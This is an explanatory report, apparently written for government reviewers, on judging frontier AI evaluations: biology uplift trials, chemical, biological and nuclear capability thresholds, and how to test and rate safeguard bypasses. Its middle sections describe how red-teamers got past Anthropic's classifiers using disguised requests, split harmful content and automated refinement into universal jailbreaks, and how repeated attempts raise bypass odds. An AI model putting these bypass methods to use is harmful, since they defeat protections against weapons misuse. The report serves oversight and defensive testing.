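The trial can't rule out an increase of 7 points, which would double the success rate from 6.6%. The researchers calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. To detect a doubling of the rate 80% of the time, they would need roughly 320 people in each group.

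"No significant difference" means that chance could easily explain the difference between the groups, not that there was no uplift. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more successes among the people with models would have put their group ahead.

Whether this matters depends on the claim that the developer and reviewer agreed to test. The trial is good evidence against the claim that models would let most beginners do this work, at least for the models of mid-2025, but it can't settle whether models would double a small chance of a catastrophe.

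The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials secretly. The researchers simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into one project. But a real group could work for more than eight weeks, study at home and ask a friend for help. The trial provides very little evidence about specialists, who could spot a model's mistakes.

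### Why the result is already old

Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to METR, and the results appeared six months after the last session. A reviewer who wanted to apply those results to a new model had to guess how much models had improved since the trial.

A later analysis suggests that the improvement matters. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Many people failed because they made a wrong choice at the computer, often after wrong advice. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials for the DNA task, only 29 chose an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded at the hands-on stage. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as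 well even with a workable approach.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. This weakens the explanation that beginners failed mainly because they lacked practical skill. If wrong advice caused much of the failure, a better model could remove that obstacle even if beginners' practical skills stayed the same.

A 2026 model would not necessarily produce a large effect. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the size of their effect is unknown. As with the RAND cyber trial of 2025, a reviewer should treat the old result as evidence about the old models.

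Trials are hard to fit into release schedules. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing training and a planned launch. The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using their results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model. Its author accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which makes it a poor plan for open-weight models.

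### The decisions of 2025: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic had to decide what to do about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the laboratory trial began. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's own planning trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored 2.53 times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic also ran expert red-teaming and tests of virology and laboratory knowledge. It concluded that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

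Anthropic therefore released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft of the weights. The company said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed these protections. It applied them because it could not rule out that need.

The figure of 2.53 measures the quality of written plans, and a plan that scores much higher than another can still contain a mistake that would ruin the attempt. The trial was probably small, since Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had samples of around 8 to 10 people. The American and British government institutes tested the model before release, but Anthropic produced the uplift figure and made the judgement based on it.

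Claude Opus 4 was later one of the models in the laboratory trial, which found no significant effect. That result suggests that a score for a written plan is a poor guide to what a beginner could do in a laboratory. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be careful, because the trial measured bench work rather than planning and could not rule out a doubling.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and run code by itself, High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution. It did not have definitive evidence that a novice could use the system to cause severe harm. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out help to people with little scientific background, and that results on tests such as the virology questions influenced them. Because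 the rating reflects what OpenAI thought it prudent to assume, a reviewer should not cite it as proof that ChatGPT agent could help someone make a weapon.

Both decisions make sense if the safeguards are ready. Classifiers can take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger may have no safeguards to deploy when the result arrives. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the protections before it had a model that needed them.

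### The findings of 2026: CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now calls two of its chemical and biological weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can help people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it can replace the specialists needed to develop new ones.

Novices are the wrong people to test for CB-2, so Anthropic's trials of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 used participants with more expertise. In a virology planning trial, specialists counted the critical failures in each plan, meaning mistakes serious enough to make it fail. *Section 2* gives an average of 4.3 for people with Mythos Preview, 5.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 but had the worse result, which suggests that differences between participants or graders affected the averages. The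 improvement with Mythos Preview may therefore be partly due to chance too.

In a second trial, participants planned a catastrophic biological attack, and the graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. *CB Threat Models*, from the same online summary, lists the weaknesses behind Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed CB-2. The model tended to choose complicated approaches over practical ones, was poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones, and struggled with problems that needed novel ideas.

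These reasons are sensible, but they depend heavily on expert opinion and describe faults that a user might be able to correct. A team with one competent biologist could reject the complicated plans and keep the useful parts, so a reviewer should ask how the model performed both with such a team and alone.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September, judging that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

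A model can significantly help a well-resourced team and still fall below CB-2, because the threshold is whether the model can replace a scarce specialist. If a team already has that specialist and the model cuts the work from three years to one, the team becomes much more dangerous even though the model has replaced nobody. An official who reads only "CB-2 not crossed" would miss this added danger.

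A company that "treats" a model as having CB-1 capabilities applies the safeguards those capabilities would require, and it may do so because it can't rule them out. Anthropic used "treat" in June and July, but in September it made the stronger claim that it judged Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities. A reviewer should ask which new result, if any, led to the change.

For now, the public must rely mainly on Anthropic's word for these findings. The company chose the tests, set the threshold and interpreted the results. METR's outside testing of Mythos 5 supported Anthropic's conclusion about automated AI research, but that has no bearing on weapons. A government reviewer with access to the model could improve on this by having its own specialists run a few of the same tasks and grade the results without seeing Anthropic's grades.

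The labels also cover both chemical and biological weapons, but the evidence on chemical weapons is weaker. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports threat models focused on biology, and nearly all the tests it lists are biological. DualChem, a set of chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, measures whether models answer dual-use questions, not whether a person could make anything with the answers. A reviewer who is told that a model is below a "chemical and biological" threshold should ask for the chemical evidence separately.

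### Nuclear testing with classified knowledge

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) shows how a developer can have its model tested against classified knowledge held by a government agency. The company and the agency each do the part of the work that the other can't.

Anthropic's partnership with the NNSA began in 2024, when NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment, according to BABL AI's *Anthropic, U.S. Energy Agency Partner to Build AI Safeguards Against Nuclear Misuse* (2025). The agency's experts could recognise a dangerous answer without telling Anthropic what made it dangerous.

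The next step was a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA drew up a list of signs of nuclear risk. Anthropic then wrote more than 300 artificial prompts rather than use real customers' conversations, and the agency checked whether the classifier had sorted them correctly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary testing and said the classifier was already running on Claude's traffic.

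On 300 prompts, 96% accuracy means about 12 mistakes. Missing a weapons question is much worse than flagging a student's question by mistake, so a reviewer should ask for the two error rates separately. Real users may also phrase questions in ways the artificial prompts did not include.

The accuracy figure also measures a safeguard, not how much the model itself knows about nuclear weapons. The public has no comparable figure from the NNSA's red-teaming, so outsiders have to trust the capability finding of an agency that can't show its evidence. This makes the agency's wording important when a finding is based on a classified annex.

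Anthropic offered the arrangement as a blueprint for other developers to work with the NNSA. It could also work for chemical and biological weapons, if government specialists supplied the warning signs and checked the results while the company ran the model. Biology would probably be harder, because much of the relevant knowledge is in ordinary journals and university laboratories, so a list of warning signs would overlap with honest researchers' everyday questions much more than a list for nuclear weapons would.

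## Testing the safeguards, and judging how serious a bypass is

Testers usually measure a model's abilities with its safeguards off, but most users get the model with them on. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a few trusted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and the public got Claude Fable 5, with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. The case for public release therefore depended on those safeguards.

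A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a reviewer can't reasonably ask for proof that none exist. It is more useful to ask how much work a jailbreak takes and what an attacker would gain before the developer noticed.

### What to ask about each layer

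Developers start by training the model to decline harmful requests. Their usual evidence is a refusal rate, the share of harmful test questions that the model declines. This rate can be misleading. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic criticised refusal rates and single-prompt tests in a November 2026 paper, because a model may behave differently as a conversation develops. A reviewer should ask for results from long conversations. They should also ask what share of honest requests the model declines, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate.

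Reviewers need a classifier's results broken down by type of request. Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. The classifiers should block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits, even though security professionals write them every day. They block many low-risk dual-use requests too, including some searches for flaws that other tools could find. They are not meant to block benign work such as debugging, but sometimes do, because Anthropic deliberately set them to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A single block rate for all four categories would not show how many requests the classifiers miss in the two dangerous categories or how many they wrongly block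 in the other two.

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the reviewer also needs the results for Opus 4.8. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* reports that Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80% of known flaws in real open-source projects with its safeguards off and 1% with them on. Running the same tasks with the safeguards on and off is a good test of whether they stop ordinary requests, but it is weak evidence about people who try to get around them unless the testers tried that too.

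An identity check matters most for the high-risk category, because a criminal and a security consultant may send the same request. Anthropic says it will block this work in Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate. The check has to establish the fact the decision depends on. A credit card shows that a customer can pay, but not that a hospital has hired them to test its network. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, partly because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A reviewer should also ask how easily a criminal could buy or steal a verified account.

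Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so the developer has to keep records and review them. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services, and says it won't use these records to train new models. Thirty days may be too short to catch an attacker who spreads the work over three months. The best test of monitoring would be to have testers run a simulated misuse campaign from several accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and record how long the staff take to notice.

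The developer also has to respond quickly once it learns of a jailbreak. For the most severe ones, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. But the promise doesn't limit how long confirmation may take. For past cases, a reviewer should ask for the dates when the report arrived, a fix went live, and someone outside the company retested it.

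People who find jailbreaks need somewhere to report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, which lets anyone report a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and share it with other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing for reports and doesn't cover biological or chemical jailbreaks. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

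Testers should try all the layers together as well as one at a time. If the trained refusals and the classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests, and they fail for unrelated reasons, only 1% get through both. If the same disguise works against both, as much as 10% could get through.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a developer receives a million requests and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, which makes 100 harmful requests and 999,900 honest ones. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will produce 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

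The classifier may still be worth having, because it stops 99 of the 100 harmful requests. But a flag is very poor evidence that a particular user is malicious, and a developer that claimed to have blocked 10,000 dangerous requests would have blocked only about 99. If staff spent five minutes on each flag, reviewing them would take about 840 hours per million requests, or 21 weeks of full-time work for one person.

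A second, more careful check can filter the flags before the staff read them. Suppose it passes on 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones. The staff would then see about 94 harmful requests and 100 honest ones, which they could read in two working days. The original classifier would still block everything it had flagged, so the second check would reduce security only slightly. This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and a reviewer should ask whether the developer has tested that.

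Stricter classifiers can also hinder defenders. Anthropic admits that the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how many more. A volunteer repairing a flaw in an open-source library could lose an afternoon to false alarms, so the reviewer should ask how many harmless requests are flagged before and after each change.

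### What a persistent user can do

If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. With 300 attempts, which software could make overnight, the chance rises to 95%.

The published figures for chemical weapons are in this range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of safety tests by a private company, puts the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 51% for Astra and 95% for Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since a user may learn from each failure or keep repeating an approach that never works. But iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found that chemical and biological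 safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

The developer can greatly reduce the danger by counting failed attempts. If it suspends an account after five blocked requests, a user with a 1% chance per attempt has just under a 5% chance of getting through. With 20 accounts, the same user's chance is back to 63%. The block rate is therefore of little use until the reviewer knows how the developer detects repeated attempts and how hard it is to open another account.

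False alarms limit how strict such a rule can be. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, an honest programmer who sends 500 requests will trigger five false flags on average, and would soon lose the account. Suspending only accounts that trigger five flags within 20 requests would be fairer. By chance alone, an honest user would do this less than once in half a million sets of 20 requests. People who work on security software all day would do it more often, because their requests resemble each other, and they are the users it is most important not to lock out.

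### What three common claims leave out

"Thousands of hours of testing" is a measure of effort rather than results. Five thousand hours could mean ten specialists working for three months or 5,000 volunteers testing for an hour each. A reviewer should ask who the testers were, what they found, and how many hours they spent on the version the company plans to release.

Tests by the nonprofit FAR.AI show how much an attacker's skill can matter. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group ran 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. Of the 448 universal jailbreaks it found in xAI's Grok 4.5, 385 came from the expert-guided attacks.

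The claim "no universal jailbreak found" leaves open whether anyone found a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour rather than a whole class of them. Anthropic made this claim when it launched Fable 5, and CyberScoop pointed out that the company didn't say whether its testers had found partial jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak can be serious if it unlocks the one step that an attacker couldn't manage alone.

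The result also depends on how "universal" is defined. FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology. An attack that worked on 70% of them would not count, even though it would be very useful to a terrorist.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by its method would cost more than $14,200. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that some safeguards are much stronger than others. But FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques and describes its standard as a minimum. Even if 1,000 random attacks of the kind it tried all failed, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still work.

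FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model, which makes its results easier to compare than most. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of their own previous model. A company could report a large improvement every year and still be far behind its competitors.

A claim that a technique was "blocked in over 99% of cases" may cover very few kinds of case. Anthropic used the phrase in June to describe how well the new Fable 5 classifier blocked one technique, which researchers at Amazon had reported. Anthropic had trained the classifier to block that technique, so a high score was expected. A harder test would use variations the company had not seen. The number of cases also matters, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give it. If testers made 200 attempts and one got through, the measured block rate would be 99.5%,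 but the true failure rate could still be nearly 3%.

### What government testers found in Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI have tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and prevents jailbreaks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's own test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. An average over a fixed set of prompts can't show what a skilled team would find if it kept trying, and the two institutes supplied such teams.

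Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both bodies unusually deep access to its safeguards. CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and got some prototypes before release. They had versions of the models with protection ranging from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an easy version and then adapt it to harder ones. Anthropic also gave them details of how the safeguards worked, a record of known weaknesses and the exact requests that the classifiers should block. They could see the score that a classifier gave each attempt, and so could tell whether they were getting closer to a bypass.

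The testers found that the early classifiers sometimes treated false statements in the text they were screening as true. The classifiers also missed some disguised requests, and could miss harmful material when each part looked harmless on its own. The testers found more than one universal jailbreak and built a system that automatically improved a weak attack until it became universal.

Anthropic fixed some of these weaknesses individually and improved the classifiers' detection of disguised text. For one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards because patching that attack alone would have left similar attacks possible. It was still using the automated system's result to make improvements when it published the account in September 2025.

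These tests are strong evidence that outside experts can find flaws a developer has missed, including some after release, but much weaker evidence about how safe the repaired classifiers were. Anthropic's account leaves out how long each jailbreak took to find, how often it worked and whether the testers failed to break the final version. The testers also had much more help than an ordinary criminal would, so their success doesn't show that a criminal would succeed. It may be a fair guide to what a foreign intelligence service could do if it had stolen the same documents.

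In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Because the wording is Anthropic's, a government reviewer should get CAISI's own findings, including how many bypass attempts were made and how many succeeded, before repeating the claim.

OpenAI's safeguards need the same kind of evidence. The results from FAR.AI and Gray Swan are useful because OpenAI didn't produce them, although Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. But they don't replace a test by people who can compare protected and unprotected versions of a model and see the classifier's scores. UK AISI's hacking challenge in July 2026 can't provide this evidence either, because the testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. A reviewer of an OpenAI model should ask the company for any findings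 by CAISI or UK AISI on its safeguards, and for details of the access the testers had.

### Four criteria for rating a bypass

When someone does find a jailbreak, the developer and the government may disagree about how bad it is. In June 2026, as it restored access to Fable 5, Anthropic proposed four criteria that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already widely available.
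- Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A draft followed in early July, with five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The scorer adds the four scores to get a level, and may then raise the level but never lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and an example of a database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

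In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar scheme called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores jailbreaks from zero to three on each of four criteria, which are nearly identical to those in the scheme above. The framework is still a draft. The Forum invited comments on Version 1.0 until 21 December and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

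The following two bypasses are invented, and the scores use the Forum's scale. The "public shortcut" is a prompt anyone can find on social media. It makes a model check a website for one common flaw, which free scanners already detect. The "specialist bypass" makes a model write malware and find unknown flaws about as well as it would without safeguards. A well-funded team took three months to discover it, and an expert has to guide the model throughout.

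| Criterion | Public shortcut | Specialist bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: free tools do the same | 3: close to the model without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0: one task only | 3: unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | 3: a novice can use it | 0: an expert has to steer |
| Discoverability | 3: anyone can look it up | 0: very expensive to find |
| Simple total | 6 | 6 |

The totals are equal, although the specialist bypass is clearly more serious. The Forum deals with this by making capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so the public shortcut can't rate highly however many people know about it. Anthropic's rule about zero gain has the same effect. But most real jailbreaks will fall between these extremes, and their ranking will depend on how the criteria are weighted. If capability gain and breadth counted double, the specialist bypass would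 score 12 and the shortcut 6. If the other two criteria counted double, the scores would be reversed. Companies and governments have not yet agreed on the weights.

A rating can also go out of date quickly. If someone posted the specialist bypass online, its discoverability would rise from 0 to 3 and its total from 6 to 9, even though the model hadn't changed. If someone then automated the expert's part, the total could reach the maximum of 12. The developer should therefore date any rating it reports to the government and say what would make the rating rise.

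Anthropic's draft doesn't name an independent scorer. A developer selling a model has a reason to score its jailbreaks low, and a researcher who wants recognition has a reason to score them high. CAISI could do the scoring or check a sample of the developer's scores. A deadline for each severity level would also help, since Anthropic's June proposal commits the company to immediate action only for the most severe class. Both schemes cover cyber operations, so a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons needs a separate assessment.

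The moving baseline may be the hardest problem to solve. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else could have would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower rating makes sense for an old flaw that defenders know about, but less sense if the baseline moves because a competitor has weak safeguards. Tom's Hardware notes that the Forum's baseline can include other models with fewer safeguards. If a jailbreak that costs $58 gets an attacker the same help from a rival's model, a bypass of the better-protected model will score lower on capability gain, even though it lets the attacker do just as much harm. A reviewer can ask for a second score against a fixed date, as with the capability tests,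 to check whether a lower rating reflects a real drop in danger.

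## Writing the finding so that a national security reader can use it

The official who decides on a release has usually not read the test results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, and a deputy secretary with a deadline may read two. Those two pages have to cover what the model can do, who could use that ability to do harm, how sure the authors are, what would change their minds, and what decision is needed and by when. "Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test" is accurate, but to use it an official also needs to know that virologists averaged 22.1% and that the test involves no laboratory work.

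### The intelligence agencies' rules for uncertain judgements

American intelligence analysts write about uncertain dangers for busy readers every day. Their rules for doing so are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The rules grew out of the failure of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether analysts express uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* gives June 2023 as the date of the latest approval.

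ICD 203 binds intelligence agencies such as the NSA. Developers and CAISI don't have to follow it, but many officials who read their findings will be used to it. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, also heads the office that issues the directive.

When analysts express a probability in words, they have to use one of two fixed sets of terms, preferably without mixing them.

| Probability | One set of terms | The other set |
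|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Findings about AI models often use phrases that would fit almost anywhere in this table. OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra could mean a probability of 5% or 90%. That was enough for OpenAI, which had decided to act in either case, but an official deciding whether a month's delay is worthwhile needs to know which. Under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

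The scale works less well for the most severe harms. In the earlier example of a $10 million delay that could prevent $1 billion of harm, any probability above 1% justified the delay. "Almost no chance" covers 1% to 5%, so the phrase could reassure an official even when delay is justified. For harms this severe, the finding should include a number or a narrow range as well as the words.

Readers can also misinterpret numbers, because a finding may contain several percentages that measure different things. If a model takes over a test network in 3 of 10 attempts, its measured success rate is 30%. The probability that its true success rate is above an agreed threshold is a separate estimate, and so is the probability that a criminal will use the model against a hospital this year. A reader could take "a 30% chance of a successful attack" to mean any of the three.

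ICD 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Suppose two teams both conclude that a model is unlikely to reach a threshold, one after 200 careful attempts and the other after an afternoon of trying a few prompts. The first team should be much more confident. An official can base a decision on its result now, but another week of testing could easily overturn the second team's result.

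Analysts must also describe their sources, including how old the information is and whether a source has a motive to mislead. In an AI finding, this might mean telling the reader that the developer ran the tests itself, hopes to launch in March, and let the reviewer read 40 of the 200 transcripts.

The directive also requires analysts to label their assumptions and consider other explanations. If a model failed a cyber test, the writer should state whether the testers checked for causes other than a lack of skill, such as a small token budget, refusals or a broken server.

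### Rewriting a vague sentence

In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. An official can't tell from this phrase whether the model had a 5% or a 40% chance of having crossed the threshold, or whether more testing would help. The following example applies ICD 203 to a similar judgement, using an invented model and invented evidence.

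> It is likely (55–80%) that the model cannot yet replace a specialist in developing a new biological weapon. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one planning trial with 12 participants and three graders. We assume that users would not correct the model's tendency to choose needlessly complicated methods, but a team with one competent biologist might. We have not yet tested such teams and will do so by 20 October. If most of them produce a workable plan, we will reverse this judgement.

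This is much less comfortable to read because it leaves a 20% to 45% chance that the model can replace the specialist, and a company may be reluctant to publish such a figure. Its staff may also disagree about the right figure. In that case, the company should tell the official about the disagreement and give both figures rather than a single one that nobody on the team believes.

### The minimum technical record

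The official's technical staff need enough detail about the tests to check the judgement. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard with 28 criteria, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. Reports on red-teaming and trials with people need further details. McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly easy to extend to other dangers such as cyberattacks.

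The table below adapts their criteria to a finding about any dual-use capability.

| Item | What to record | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, whether it is the one for release and, if not, how their abilities differ | Earlier versions are often weaker |
| Safeguards | Which were on, how hard the testers tried to get past them, and how many tasks the model refused | Refusals can look like a lack of ability. Removing safeguards can also lower a score: on two tests, OpenAI's o1 did better with them than without |
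| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, token limits and hours of staff effort | A low score may reflect a weak attempt |
| Runs | How many, the average, the best result and the uncertainty | An average can hide one very dangerous answer |
| Baseline | The number of human experts, their qualifications, time limit and pay; or the score of an earlier model | Badly motivated experts score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is |
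| Failures and exclusions | Crashed runs, discarded questions and the reasons for discarding them | Dropping a few results can change the conclusion |
| Who did the work | The developer's role, who graded the answers, and whether they knew which ones came from the model | AI graders sometimes favour answers from their own model family |
| Limits | What the authors could not test, where they disagreed, and how long they had to consider the results | A team with two days may have missed something |

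A report can give the basics in a few sentences. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by stating that it had tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological content filters off. The model beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio called the model's performance on agentic tasks strong but the evidence for it less conclusive. The reader learns that the evaluators had about a week and which of their results to rely on.

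Government guidance covers some of the same topics. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026, on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March. NAAIMES, an international network of AI institutes, published its own guide for outside evaluators in July, but left out how to interpret results, test safeguards and handle the special problems of testing agents (NAAIMES 2026). An evaluator could follow that guide closely and still give the official no conclusion. ICD 203 is useful here because it deals mainly with conclusions.

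STREAM measures how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was, so a report on a badly designed test can get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

### How three system cards scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 8 were fully met by at least one card, another 8 were partly met by at least one, and the remaining 7 were met by none.

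The results for individual tests were worse. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The Claude Opus 4 card met 11 of 23 for its best-described test, and the Gemini card met 5 of 19 for its best-described test.

Some of the missing details would have changed a reader's impression of the model. OpenAI's card reported 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test for both o3 and the older o1, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format, where the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where they must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have known about the recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the card came out.

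Google DeepMind's card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three tests and might have equalled them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test. Anthropic's card described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan.

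None of the three cards said concretely which results would have led to a different conclusion. For an official, this may be the most serious gap, since a finding that no result could have changed is hardly evidence. STREAM encourages developers to decide this before testing and tell someone credible. In its sample text, a developer tells UK AISI and CAISI in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.

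This small study covers cards from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and all three of its authors had helped write the standard. They chose some of the most detailed cards of the time, so a typical card was probably worse. Newer cards may be better. Developers also share details privately with government testers, so a sparse card doesn't prove that the testing wasn't thorough.

### Safety cases

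A safety case is a structured argument that a release is acceptable. It divides that conclusion into smaller claims and links each to evidence. For an invented model called Larch 4, the developer might argue that a public release would not noticeably increase ransomware attacks on hospitals. The supporting claims might be that classifiers block requests to write exploits, that monitoring suspends persistent users within an hour, and that only verified professionals can use the less restricted version.

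McCaslin and colleagues consider safety cases an excellent example of how to connect evidence with a conclusion, though far more detailed than a system card needs to be. It is also easier to see what a new fact changes in a safety case than in a list of 40 test results. If someone discovers how to open 50 accounts a day, the reader can find the claim about monitoring, see that it no longer holds, and judge whether the rest of the argument still supports the conclusion.

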